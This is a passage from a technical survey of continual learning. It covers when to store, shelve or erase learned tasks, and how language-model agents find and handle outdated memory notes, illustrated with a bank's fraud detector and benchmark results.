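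Adding this pool to seven kinds of forecasting model lowered the error in 47 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. The average reduction across all 56 was 3.5%, and the largest was 23.9%, on exchange rates. The pool made no difference on road traffic, because the data fluctuated without forming distinct concepts. Matching by inputs is risky for fraud detection, because if a scam returns with the same kinds of payment but reversed warning signs, the system will revive a model that gives wrong answers. The bank should check any revived model against the first confirmed frauds of the new wave.

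### How much relearning a stored task saves

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured when stored knowledge is worth having in *Recall or Relearn?*. They used TabPFN, a network that predicts the label of a new table row from up to 1,000 labelled rows given as input. Its weights never change, so the learner forgets a concept when that concept's rows drop out of the input and remembers it when they are put back.

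Just after an old concept returned, a learner that kept only the latest 1,000 rows was between 17% and 51% accurate, while one with stored rows from the right concept was at least 99% accurate. Much of that improvement was possible without storage. A learner that discarded its rows after detecting a change reached 81% to 88% over the same period, because it could relearn these concepts from about 200 rows.

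Some concepts take much longer to relearn. In artificial data, Wu and colleagues found that the simplest took 50 rows and the hardest more than 1,000. They prove that, if the stored rows are pure and the best set of rows is clearly ahead, the average gain from recalling a concept over relearning it is approximately

(1/J) Σ max(0, a_stored − a_j), summed over j = 1 to J − 1

where J is the number of batches in the concept's new appearance, a_stored is the accuracy with stored rows, and a_j is the accuracy after relearning from j batches. Suppose stored knowledge gives 95% accuracy, and a relearning detector reaches 75%, 85%, 90%, 93% and then 95% after one to five batches. The differences add up to 37 points. Over a wave of ten batches, recall is worth 3.7 points of accuracy on average, but over a wave of 50 it is worth only 0.7. Short waves of scams that are hard to learn therefore have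 the strongest claim on storage.

The experiments fit this pattern. On artificial streams, a method that uses stored rows beat discarding by up to 8.5 points in the hardest setting. It gained only 0.1 points on six standard generators of artificial data, whose concepts are easy to learn.

Stored knowledge is useful only if the learner separates it correctly by concept. When Wu and colleagues cut eight streams into fixed segments that matched the concepts, storing the segments gained 3.1 points over discarding them. When they moved the concept boundaries by 200 rows, so that many segments mixed two concepts, storing lost 3.7 points. Cutting the stream at detected changes in the data largely solved the problem, and storing then beat discarding on 70 of 72 new streams.

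Gains on real data were smaller. The method did better than keeping only the latest 1,000 rows on 24 of 29 streams, by an average of 0.58 points over all 29. But keeping the latest 3,000 rows did better than a version of the method on 21 of the 29 and took less than half the time. Storing concepts still did better on average because of large gains on a few streams, including 6.9 points on Rialto, which follows a daily cycle. A bank should try a longer window of recent data before it builds a library of old scams.

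### Pruning the store

A store that keeps everything grows without limit, and a learner that checks every entry gets slower as the store grows. Wu and colleagues limit this by merging duplicates. They add a new segment to an existing entry if using that entry's rows raises the error on the segment by no more than two percentage points. With fixed segments, the network consulted an average of 8.4 sets of rows per batch, compared with 14.2 without merging, and accuracy was about the same or slightly better.

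The usual rules for deleting entries work badly for annual tasks. The method of Wu and colleagues keeps 12 entries and drops the least recently used. Fake shops are idle for 48 weeks a year, so their entry would often be the next to go. Zhan and colleagues delete a model when

idle time > 1.5 × total time in use

A model that had been active for one four-week wave would be deleted after six idle weeks, 42 weeks before the scam came back. The multiplier would have to be at least 12 to keep it. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a system could move models to disk instead of deleting them, which would avoid most of the harm if someone remembered to check the disk when the scam returned.

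A better rule would multiply each entry's chance of return by the number of payments needed to relearn it, then drop the entry with the lowest product. A scam that appeared last week but takes 50 payments to relearn could then be dropped before the fake shops. The bank could also keep seasonal entries on disk and load them only when the sales approach, instead of checking them all year.

### When the stream repeats its own lessons

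If old tasks return often enough, their repetition partly replaces a replay buffer. Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, trained image classifiers on 500 successive sets of data. After its first appearance, each class had a 20% chance of appearing in any later set. A network without replay at first completely forgot classes that were missing from the current set, but it retained more and more as training continued. The accuracy gap between it and a network with replay shrank from about 25 percentage points after 100 sets to 7 points after 500.

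Rare classes still needed help in another experiment, where 90% of the classes appeared in every set once introduced and the other 10% had only a one-in-ten chance of appearing. The table shows the final accuracy on 100 image classes under different rules for filling a buffer of 2,000 examples.

| Rule for filling the buffer | Classes missing from the current set | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 5.0% | 58.0% |
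| Random sample of the history | 11.4% | 57.7% |
| Equal share for each class | 30.9% | 59.5% |
| Larger share for rarer classes | 52.2% | 60.8% |

The last rule, which Hemati and colleagues proposed, suits the fake-shop scam. The learner already practices on frequent scams in the stream, so the buffer can concentrate on rare ones. On a harder dataset, the rule raised accuracy on missing classes from 2.0% without a buffer to 22.0%, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 33.5% to 33.0%. The rule also treats every rare class as if it will return, so a scam that appeared once and ended for good would get and keep one of the largest shares of the buffer.

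*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) points out that when every class returns on a short, fixed schedule, a method that relearns quickly is hard to tell from one that remembers. The bank can tell which its detector does by scoring it on the first payments of a new wave, before it trains on them. A learner that remembers a task may still not get better at it. In *NeuMoSync* (2026), one task returned after every few others, and existing methods maintained their accuracy on it but gained little from each return.

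### Four ways to forget, from the easiest to undo

Once the bank has estimated how likely a task is to return, it can choose how thoroughly to forget it. The order in the table applies if the bank saves a copy of the weights before relaxing their protection.

| Means | What it frees | What the bank can lose | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop retrieving or replaying old examples | Training time in every batch | Old answers, gradually, as new training overwrites them | Replay the examples again |
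| Relax the protection of old weights | Room for new learning | Old answers, including those of other tasks that use the same weights | Reload the saved weights |
| Move the task to a separate module or checkpoint | Capacity and training time in the live model | The benefit of later training, and all use of the task if nobody notices its return | Load the copy |
| Alter the weights to erase the task | Capacity, and storage if the bank also deletes its copies | The old answers permanently, and perhaps some accuracy on other tasks | Relearn from new data |

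When a task hasn't appeared for a long time, stopping its replay is a sensible first response. The examples cost little to keep on disk, and the detector doesn't forget its old answers immediately. A system like TabPFN doesn't forget them at all, because its weights never change.

Relaxing protection goes further, because it lets new training overwrite old weights. Suppose an old task works best with a weight at 0, a new task works best with it at 1, and both errors are quadratic. If the penalty protecting the old value is nine times as strong as the pull of the new task, the weight settles at 0.1. If the bank makes the two equal, the weight moves to 0.5, and without the penalty it moves to 1. With EWC, the bank can relax the penalty for a single task only if it has stored that task's importance values separately. Posterior tempering loosens all old knowledge at once. Restoring the penalty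 later would protect only what was left, so the bank needs a copy of the old weights.

A separate module preserves the old answers exactly. *Neural Subspace Reallocation* (2026) stored an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of five tasks that returned in a cycle. When a task returned, the learner took an average of 1.27 training steps to recover 97% of its original accuracy with the stored adapter, compared with 13.33 without it. This saved only about a dozen small batches per return. A bank would save much more time by storing an adapter for a scam that takes weeks to relearn.

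A stored module also lacks whatever the live model learns after the module is stored. Last year's fake-shop module won't have been trained on this year's payment methods, so the bank should expect to update it when the scam returns.

### Erasing what the user names

Selective forgetting methods remove tasks or classes that a user has named, so they don't help decide which ones to forget. They are the natural choice when the bank knows that a task has ended or when the law requires deletion.

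The first of these methods, from Shibata and colleagues (2021), gives each class a mnemonic code, an extra input that stands in for the class's old examples. Later training uses only the codes of classes the user wants to keep, so the model should forget the others. Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Learning and Selective Forgetting via Contrastive Strategy*, object that this only ignores the deleted classes instead of actively removing them, so forgetting is slow.

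Their own method works on the features, the internal signals that a network computes from each image. It pulls the features of each class on the user's keep list towards that class's average. For each class on the delete list, it adds a penalty of

Σ 1 / |f_i − p|

where f_i is the feature vector of one example and p is the class average. The penalty is largest when the features are close together, so training scatters them, as in a network that never learned the class. Examples of a deleted class can then end up with almost any label, which lowers accuracy on the classes that remain. When the task is to label each pixel of an image, the method avoids this by moving deleted classes towards "background". A fraud detector has no such neutral answer, so the bank would have to decide how to treat payments that resemble an erased scam.

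*Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025) compares several ways to delete a whole task. In the test below, a network learned ten tasks of ten image classes each and received three deletion requests along the way. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Means of deletion | Accuracy on kept tasks | Accuracy on deleted tasks | Size with all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
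| Mnemonic codes | 56.6% | 52.9% | 81 MB |
| Delete the record of which weights the task uses | 75.0% | 58.2% | 107 MB |
| Reset the task's weights (PALL) | 72.4% | Chance | 107 MB |
| Delete a separate model for the task | 73.2% | Chance | 813 MB |

Mnemonic codes barely removed anything. The researchers also adapted an earlier method, PackNet, to forget a task by deleting the record of its weights, but most of the knowledge stayed in the network. That would fail if the bank had to erase the task, but if it only wanted to shelve it, the bank could keep the record and restore the old answers exactly.

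Like ETCL, PALL (the researchers' own method) gives each task a frozen sub-network that later tasks can use, and it requires the identity of the current task. To delete a task, PALL resets the weights trained on it to random values. This worsens performance on any later task that relied on those weights, so PALL retrains the affected weights on a few stored examples. Only 1% to 4% of the weights needed retraining, and each deletion lowered accuracy on the remaining tasks by about 0.4 points on average. Using a separate model for each task avoids that loss, but the separate models took up 4.3 to 12 times as much space as PALL in the three main experiments.

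Erasing a task can also help the learner with later ones. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights, and gives it a separate short code for each task. To erase a task, the method trains the hypernetwork to produce random noise from that task's code and penalizes changes to the weights it generates for the other tasks. It needs none of the erased task's old data.

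On one image dataset, average accuracy on the kept tasks was 55.2% with erasure and 50.5% when the hypernetwork only learned. On a second, it was 62.7% with erasure and 60.5% without. On two easier datasets, erasure made almost no difference, probably because the hypernetwork still had spare capacity. The researchers chose the tasks to erase at random, so the gain came from freeing capacity. This result supports erasing finished tasks when a model is nearly full, but in a bank with spare capacity, erasure would help little and would prevent the knowledge from being reused.

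### A controller for shelving and restoring

*Towards Reversible Forgetting* proposes a controller that would manage these decisions for an AI agent's stored knowledge. Active knowledge is in normal use, dormant knowledge is out of use but recoverable, and the controller can't restore retired knowledge by itself. At each step, it gives an item a relevance score:

R = αS + βU + γC − δA − λH

The score rises with the item's similarity to current conditions (S), usefulness (U) and reliability (C), and falls with its staleness (A) and the harm it does (H). The Greek letters are weights that the operator sets. To avoid reacting to a single bad reading, the controller smooths the score:

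smoothed score = ρ × previous smoothed score + (1 − ρ) × R

An active item becomes dormant after its smoothed score has been below the lower of two thresholds several times in a row, or immediately if a policy forbids its use. To become active again, its score has to be above the higher threshold several times in a row. The gap between the thresholds stops an item from switching back and forth when its score hovers around one value.

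Suppose ρ is 0.8, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6, and the controller requires three readings in a row. If an item's score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 once and then recovers, the smoothed score falls only to 0.74 and the item stays active. If the score stays at 0.1, the item becomes dormant at the ninth low reading. When the score later jumps back to 0.9, the item qualifies for return at the seventh high reading.

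A dormant item must pass a shadow test before it returns. The controller tries the item's knowledge without letting it affect real decisions, and restores it only if it would have improved results by more than a set amount. This protects against a task that looks familiar but now has different answers, such as a scam that returns with its signs reversed. Retirement requires a long dormancy, then approval from the item's owner or under a policy. The controller records every change of state and the evidence for it in a ledger, so that people can later see why the agent stopped using something.

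*Towards Reversible Forgetting* reports no experiments and describes its claims as "design hypotheses, not demonstrated advantages". It suggests testing the controller on environments that change and then return to their original state, and comparing it with simpler rules such as keeping everything or dropping the least recently used item.

The delays that keep the controller stable could make a bank restore knowledge too late. With the settings above and one reading a week, fake-shop knowledge would qualify for return after seven weeks, but the wave lasts only four. Daily readings would cut the delay to a week, though the shadow test would still have to wait for fraud reports. The bank could avoid most of the delay by restoring the knowledge shortly before each sales season. It should also base retirement on missed seasons, because a limit of six months' dormancy would make the fake-shop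 knowledge eligible for retirement every year.

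## Finding obsolete entries in the memory of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can learn without changing the model's weights, by writing notes to an external store and looking them up later. New notes don't overwrite old ones, so the agent avoids the usual kind of catastrophic forgetting. But old notes don't fade, so the agent has to forget deliberately, by correcting a note, deleting it or choosing not to retrieve it.

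Suppose the bank's fraud investigators use such an agent. Two years ago it wrote the note "Checkout at machine speed suggests a stolen card". Last month it added "Customers' AI agents now check out at machine speed". When an investigator asks about a fast checkout, the agent searches its store, copies the best-matching notes into the model's input and answers from them. A note about a contradicted task, like the older one here, can do harm whenever its subject comes up, while notes about a finished task do little harm because nobody asks the questions that would retrieve them.

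### Why similarity brings back old notes

Agents usually search their memory by turning the question and every note into vectors, then picking the notes whose vectors are closest to the question's. An outdated note matches about as well as the note that replaced it, because both are about the same subject. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who moved from the team Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. A question about his current team names Sagan but neither team, so similarity to the question gives no basis for ranking the later note higher.

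Murshed tested this on 468 facts from the open database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020. Similarity search ranked an outdated note first for 53% of the questions. A simple remedy is to take the two closest notes and put the newer one first. A stronger remedy is to overwrite the old note when a new note concerns the same fact. The table shows how often the top note was current and how often two language models answered correctly from the top five notes.

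| Method | Top note current | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwrite notes on the same fact | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Putting the newer note first doubled the share of searches with a current note on top, but made Qwen2.5's answers much worse. The old note was still in the input, and the model often used it. When Murshed reversed the order of the notes, the effect on Qwen2.5 changed from a loss of 22.9 points to a gain of 13.9, so the model probably treated the last note in the list as the latest. Showing each note's year solved most of the problem for both models without removing anything from the store.

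*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a single outdated note. The researchers gave two models 74 questions, each with the current note and three unrelated ones, and both models answered every question correctly. They then replaced one unrelated note with the outdated version. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3 14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the outdated answer, even though the notes were numbered and the prompt explained that higher numbers meant newer notes.

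Those models may also have preferred the old notes because the outdated facts often matched what they had learned in training, while the "current" ones were invented, such as that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. Murshed's facts were real, which may partly explain why dates worked so well there.

### Changes that nobody announces

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a test of 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without openly contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user who has said that she lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the others, a change in one thing affects another. A user who cycles to work breaks a leg playing basketball. He doesn't mention cycling, but an agent that plans his commute should stop suggesting the bike.

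A language model wrote the remarks, another model rejected pairs that were too obvious, and human experts reviewed the rest. Chao and colleagues then placed each pair in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, filled with unrelated conversations. They tested each scenario with three kinds of question, for a total of 1,200 questions.

| Probe | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognizes that the old belief no longer holds |
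| Premise resistance | As the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Rejects the premise |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | Takes the injury into account without a reminder |

The next table shows the percentage of good answers. "Direct" conflicts concern the same thing, and "indirect" ones follow from a change elsewhere. The Claude result comes from the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems using GPT-4o-mini.

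| System | Overall | State: direct | State: indirect | Premise: direct | Premise: indirect | Adaptation: direct | Adaptation: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
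| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| CUPMEM | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

The best existing system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. It recognized 92% of direct changes when asked outright, but rejected only 30% of the questions that assumed the old state. This is a serious weakness for the bank's agent, because an investigator who asks why a fast checkout is fraudulent is assuming the old rule.

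Adding a memory system usually didn't help. Four systems built on GPT-4o-mini scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below the same model reading the conversation directly. LightMem did better, but its failures show that finding the new remark isn't enough. Its search found that remark for 77.5% of the premise questions, yet the agent answered 99% of those badly. LightMem also missed chances to correct its store earlier, when the new remark arrived. Its search brought up the old remark in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for an update.

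### How CUPMEM revises its notes

CUPMEM, a prototype from the same researchers, does most of its checking when new information arrives. It files every note under an area of the user's life and a more specific slot within it. After each conversation, it works through these steps:

1. It extracts possible changes in the user's situation, such as a broken leg.
2. It collects old notes that the change might affect. These come from the same slots, from other slots that a model considers related, and from a general similarity search.
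3. A model decides whether to keep each old note, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown.
4. When a question comes, the agent treats only active notes as current facts. It can use stale notes as history, but it rejects premises based on them.

The second step lets the agent connect a leg injury to a note about commuting by bicycle. A health problem can affect commuting, so the agent reviews the note even if it shares no words with the description of the injury.

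CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by recognizing changes and rejecting premises. It scored only 32% and 43% on adaptation, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was better at blocking old beliefs than at acting on new ones. Chao and colleagues designed both the test and the system, which may have favoured CUPMEM, although they fixed its slots before the evaluation.

A broken leg heals, so the note about cycling is only dormant, and the agent should shelve it until the user recovers, as the controller in *Towards Reversible Forgetting* would. STALE's probes test whether an agent stops using a note, but not whether it starts using the note again at the right time.

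### Scores of newer models

The 55.2% comes from models released by March 2026, so it may understate what agents can do now. In September, *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the indirect conflicts with a different set of models and a different format, in which one agent leaves a team of five, the other four change the shared plans, and the first agent returns with its old notes.

With a static memory, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5 122B 28.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22.1%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original format. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the indirect conflicts there, and Gemini 3 Flash is a lighter model from the same family, so the new format is probably easier.

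More recent models also did poorly on Memora, a test of conversations over weeks and months that deducts points for using outdated information. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* reports spot checks of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. After a simulated quarter, these models scored between 13 and 25 out of 100 on remembering the user's current situation, and between 48 and 73 on recommendations. The checks used only one simulated user, and neither comparison includes the newest models of late 2026. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a stronger model alone will solve the problem.

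### Following the consequences of a change

An agent also stores conclusions that it drew from earlier notes, and these can become wrong when the notes do. In *MemDerive* (October 2026), a test of how often agents update such conclusions, memory systems updated 82.4% of answers when a new record stated the change, but only 41.1% when the change had to be inferred. Searching the original records worked better in the second case, at 63.1%. Condensing records into notes seems to lose some of the connections between the records, so an agent should keep the originals.

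*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores those connections explicitly in a provenance graph, a record of which notes support or use others. Suppose a note that a hotel has rooms supports the claim that the hotel suits a trip, and a travel plan uses that claim. When the hotel sells out, PACMI marks the first note as replaced and follows the links to the claim and the plan. It then ranks each note higher or lower in searches about the present, depending on the note's state.

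| State | Example | Adjustment to search score |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The traveller likes quiet hotels | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | The hotel suits the trip | +0.04 |
| Historical only | The plan to stay there | −0.10 |
| Superseded | The hotel has rooms | −0.22 |

PACMI keeps every note in its store. For questions about the past, it favours historical and superseded notes. Before answering, it also checks whether the question assumes something that is no longer true.

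Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with one question about the present, one about the past, and one with an outdated premise. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The whole difference came from the outdated-premise questions, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%. A method that let a model rewrite old notes in place correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because the rewriting had erased the evidence.

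The test offers much less support for following the links than for the premise check. Without the premise check, PACMI got 50 of the 100 premise questions wrong instead of 3. It made 11 errors instead of 3 when it didn't follow the links, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old notes, and the model usually saw five entries, including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself. A larger store would test the links better, but it would be harder to build, because Wang and colleagues supplied the links in every case, whereas a real agent would have to infer them from text.

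### Outdated maps

Outdated notes can be more dangerous when an agent acts on them. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had language models cross an 8 × 8 grid of ice and deadly holes. The agent started with a note for each square on whether it was safe. The researchers then switched about nine squares, in clusters, some from safe to hole and others from hole to safe.

The table shows how often agents died when they read the current grid as text. In the self-check, the model looked through all 64 notes once and removed those that conflicted with the grid. In the batched audit, it checked them ten at a time. Each figure comes from 250 attempts.

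| Model | No notes | All notes | Self-check | Batched audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

All four models died more often with unchecked notes than with none. GPT-4o's fatal attempts averaged 8.5 steps and its successful ones 14.5, because it followed the notes straight into holes. However, the agents could always see the whole current grid, so even correct notes gave them no new information. Discarding every note would do more harm in a building where most rooms are out of sight.

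Checking notes against the world works only if the agent perceives the world correctly. When four models read the grid as text, all of them found outdated notes with average F1 scores above 0.88. When they saw the same grid as a picture, Qwen still scored 0.887, but GLM fell to 0.067. GLM's explanations were fluent and confident, but it was no more likely to flag a "safe" note when the picture showed a hole there than when it didn't.

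Even a perfect audit wouldn't prevent every death. When Sun and Zhang gave GPT-4o correct labels for the outdated notes, it did no better than when it audited the notes itself. It still sometimes stepped into a hole after the misleading note was removed.

### Fixed rules

The simplest rule is to use the newest note when notes conflict. It takes almost no computation and works well when someone states the new fact directly. *TEPA* (2026) reports that in one such test, this rule reached 89.0% accuracy, the same as the paper's own more elaborate method, while a store that only adds notes reached 58.3%.

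Both TEPA and Poikarayil and colleagues used questions from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark whose rule is that newer statements replace older ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, applied that rule mechanically and got 80.25% of the conflict questions right. For 67 of the questions they got wrong, the official answer followed only from statements that the rule had overwritten, so a system that forgot correctly would lose points on them. For instance, a later statement gave India's capital as Grosseto, but the official answer was still New Delhi.

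To apply the rule, an agent must recognize that two notes concern the same fact. Murshed tested how much harder this becomes when later notes use short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The table shows how often the top note was current.

| How the agent matches notes | Full names throughout | Short forms in later notes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name, when writing | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a threshold, when writing | 85.9% | 51.3% |
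| Approximate name, when writing | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Approximate name, when writing and searching | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Perfect matching, when writing | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Approximate name matching worked about as well as perfect matching once the agent also used it to search, but it needed a list of the people and organizations that the notes might mention. Name matching would not connect a note about a broken leg with one about a bicycle. The newest note also doesn't always have the most current information. If a customer mentions an old address in passing today, a rule that favors the newest note could replace the current address with the old one.

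### Model judgement when writing or reading

A model that checks old notes when it writes a new one can catch indirect changes before any question is asked, but its mistakes can be permanent. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method that retrieves the five stored notes closest to each new one and lets a model keep, rewrite or delete them. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions, 98.0% of the final answers were correct. With the smaller Qwen2.5 14B, ERASE also deleted notes about people the new note didn't mention, and the search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of the facts.

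Correctly marking obsolete entries also helps only if the search uses the marks. In Murshed's tests, the memory system Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use this information. The top result was current only 34.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when Murshed made the search put valid results first.

If the model judges the notes when it reads them, the agent can keep every note and take the latest evidence into account, but it has to repeat the check at each reading. TRACE works this way. When an agent returns to its team, a broad scan picks out events that might have undermined its old notes, and a second check decides whether each one did. This raised scores on the indirect conflicts from 70.3% to 88.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 28.3% to 52.3% for Qwen3.5 122B, and from 22.1% to 54.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

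Xiong and colleagues also compared TRACE with CUPMEM on 60 of these episodes, using the Qwen model.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Static memory | 33.3% | About 217,000 |
| TRACE, which checks when reading | 58.9% | About 500,000 |
| CUPMEM, which checks when writing | 80.6% | About 1,995,000 |

CUPMEM was much more accurate than TRACE but used four times as many tokens. It might compare better in a store that serves many questions, because the agent does most of the checking only once. On Memora, where users usually state their changes openly, TRACE did not consistently improve results. The bank could therefore date its notes and use the newest-note rule for simple updates, and keep model judgement for changes with wider consequences, such as a customer's move abroad.

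### Expected lifetimes

Some notes go out of date without any new remark to reveal it. An agent can still estimate how long facts of that kind usually last. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, does this with survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The chance that a fact is still current after time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

where τ sets the typical lifetime and κ shows how the risk changes with age. If κ is 1, a fact's age makes no difference to how much longer it will last. If κ is less than 1, a fact that has already lasted a long time is less likely to change soon. For example, suppose τ is 100 days and κ is 0.5. A new fact has a 37% chance of lasting 100 days, but one that has already lasted 400 days has a 79% chance of lasting another 100.

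Karhade fitted this model to the histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. Half of the opening sentences changed within about 43 days, while the median entry in an information box lasted ten years. κ was below 1 in every group of facts that changed. It was also below 1 in nine out of ten groups in simulated patient records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on a fixed schedule.

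The method ranks notes by multiplying a power of their similarity to the question by a power of S(t). On artificial data, a ranking score (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell from 0.274 without decay to 0.015 when every fact had the same decay rate. Learning a separate rate for each kind of fact, setting and subject brought the score back to 0.260, so even the best decay was no better than none on this measure.

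Other systems set lifetimes with less data. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), a language model estimates how quickly each note will go out of date as the agent stores it. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives each category of note a fixed half-life, from 19 days for facts about a person's identity to 4 days for logistics. Health notes have a half-life of 12 days, so after six months a note about an allergy would keep less than 0.01% of its original weight, unless something renewed it. Forgetting an allergy would be dangerous, so an expected lifetime is more useful for choosing which notes to recheck than for deciding which to hide.

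### Facts held in the model's weights

Language models also hold facts in their weights, where there are no separate entries to date or delete. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, built a small add-on to a model's weights in which each fact can fade at its own pace. The add-on has 32 columns of weights, and each fact uses two of them. If Δt days pass between events, every column B_i shrinks to

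B_i exp(−Δt/τ_i)

A controller network decides whether to store a fact, how many training steps to use for it and what lifespan τ to give its columns. A second add-on infers a fact's age from how much of its trace is left. The researchers trained it to give the stored answer when the trace is strong and "Unknown" when it is weak.

In tests on 15 simulated users, the best ordinary continual-learning method recalled 82% of the facts that were still valid, but it never answered "Unknown" about one that had expired. Its accuracy averaged 42% across five kinds of fact, compared with 56% for the new system and 50% for a store of written notes that used similar computation. The new system was weakest on lasting facts, recalling only 34% of them while they were valid. When a short-lived fact later used one of the same columns, its lifespan replaced that column's, so the lasting fact faded too.

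The store of written notes reached 64% when the researchers specified how long each fact would remain valid, and 82% when they also used a much larger model. Knowing when facts expire thus mattered more than whether they were stored in notes or weights.

Developers who continue a model's pretraining on new text have less control over individual facts. Training on new text alone makes the model worse at old text, as in the news experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues. Mixing in old text protects what the model learned from it, including statements that are no longer true. A single ratio of old to new text has the same weakness as a single time window, because subjects go out of date at different rates. Much of mathematics stays true for centuries, while a list of government ministers may be wrong within a year. Developers could instead choose a ratio for each subject and date every document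 so that the model can learn when the document's statements applied.

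## Checking that the right things were forgotten

After the bank's fraud detector has set aside what it learned about one kind of fraud, discarded what it learned about another and reversed its rule about fast checkouts, the bank has to check whether those decisions were right. It can't tell from the scores that researchers usually report.

### Why average accuracy can't reward forgetting

Final average accuracy gives each of T old tasks a weight of 1/T. Suppose the bank has stored tests for 20 old kinds of fraud, and the detector's accuracy on cloned magnetic stripes drops from 90% to 50% after customers have stopped swiping cards. The score falls by two points. Forgetting can offset this loss only if it improves accuracy on the other stored tests. Better results on new kinds of fraud don't count until the bank adds tests for them.

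When a new task contradicts an old one, average accuracy over both can fail to show whether the detector learned the new rule. Suppose the bank keeps its old checkout test and adds a new one with the same payments but reversed labels. A detector that gets a fraction a of the new labels right gets 1 − a of the old ones right, so its average over the two tests is always 50%, whether it learned the new rule perfectly or still follows the old rule.

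Average forgetting, which *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* reports alongside accuracy, has the same problem. If the detector correctly reverses its checkout rule and its accuracy on the old labels falls from 90% to 10%, the metric counts the 80-point drop as forgetting. Mean performance over all tasks so far is also a common metric for reinforcement learning agents, according to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *ForgetBench* (2026), which edits facts in language models, averages retention over all past edits. It also reports a memory half-life, the number of further edits after which retention falls to half its initial level. The half-life measures how fast a model forgets, but not whether it should have kept the facts.

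Sanati and colleagues argue that a measure of forgetting shouldn't count justified changes of belief. They also point out that a learner can lose useful knowledge without an immediate effect on its performance, so a score based on current data can miss the loss until an old task returns. In the random-label tests of *SingularClip* (2026), the labels change with every task and the old ones never come back, so the tests would never show such a loss.

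### What a fair test needs

The test stream needs some tasks that end, some that return with the same answers, and some that keep their inputs while their answers reverse. If no tasks return, the test doesn't penalize a learner that erases everything. Without endings and reversals, a learner that keeps everything can fail only by running out of room or by mixing up tasks that are all still valid. The photographs in CLEAR stay useful throughout, and the benchmarks used for DEDUCE test every old class to the end, so neither can show whether a learner recognizes an obsolete task.

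A test should make a dormant task look exactly like a finished one until it returns, and should vary the gaps between appearances, because a learner can do well on a regular schedule without recognizing anything. *Neural Subspace Reallocation* ran three tasks in a fixed cycle and counted the training steps each learner needed to recover an old task. Its learned policy needed 3.33 steps on average and a policy that simply took turns needed 4.06, a difference well within the uncertainty.

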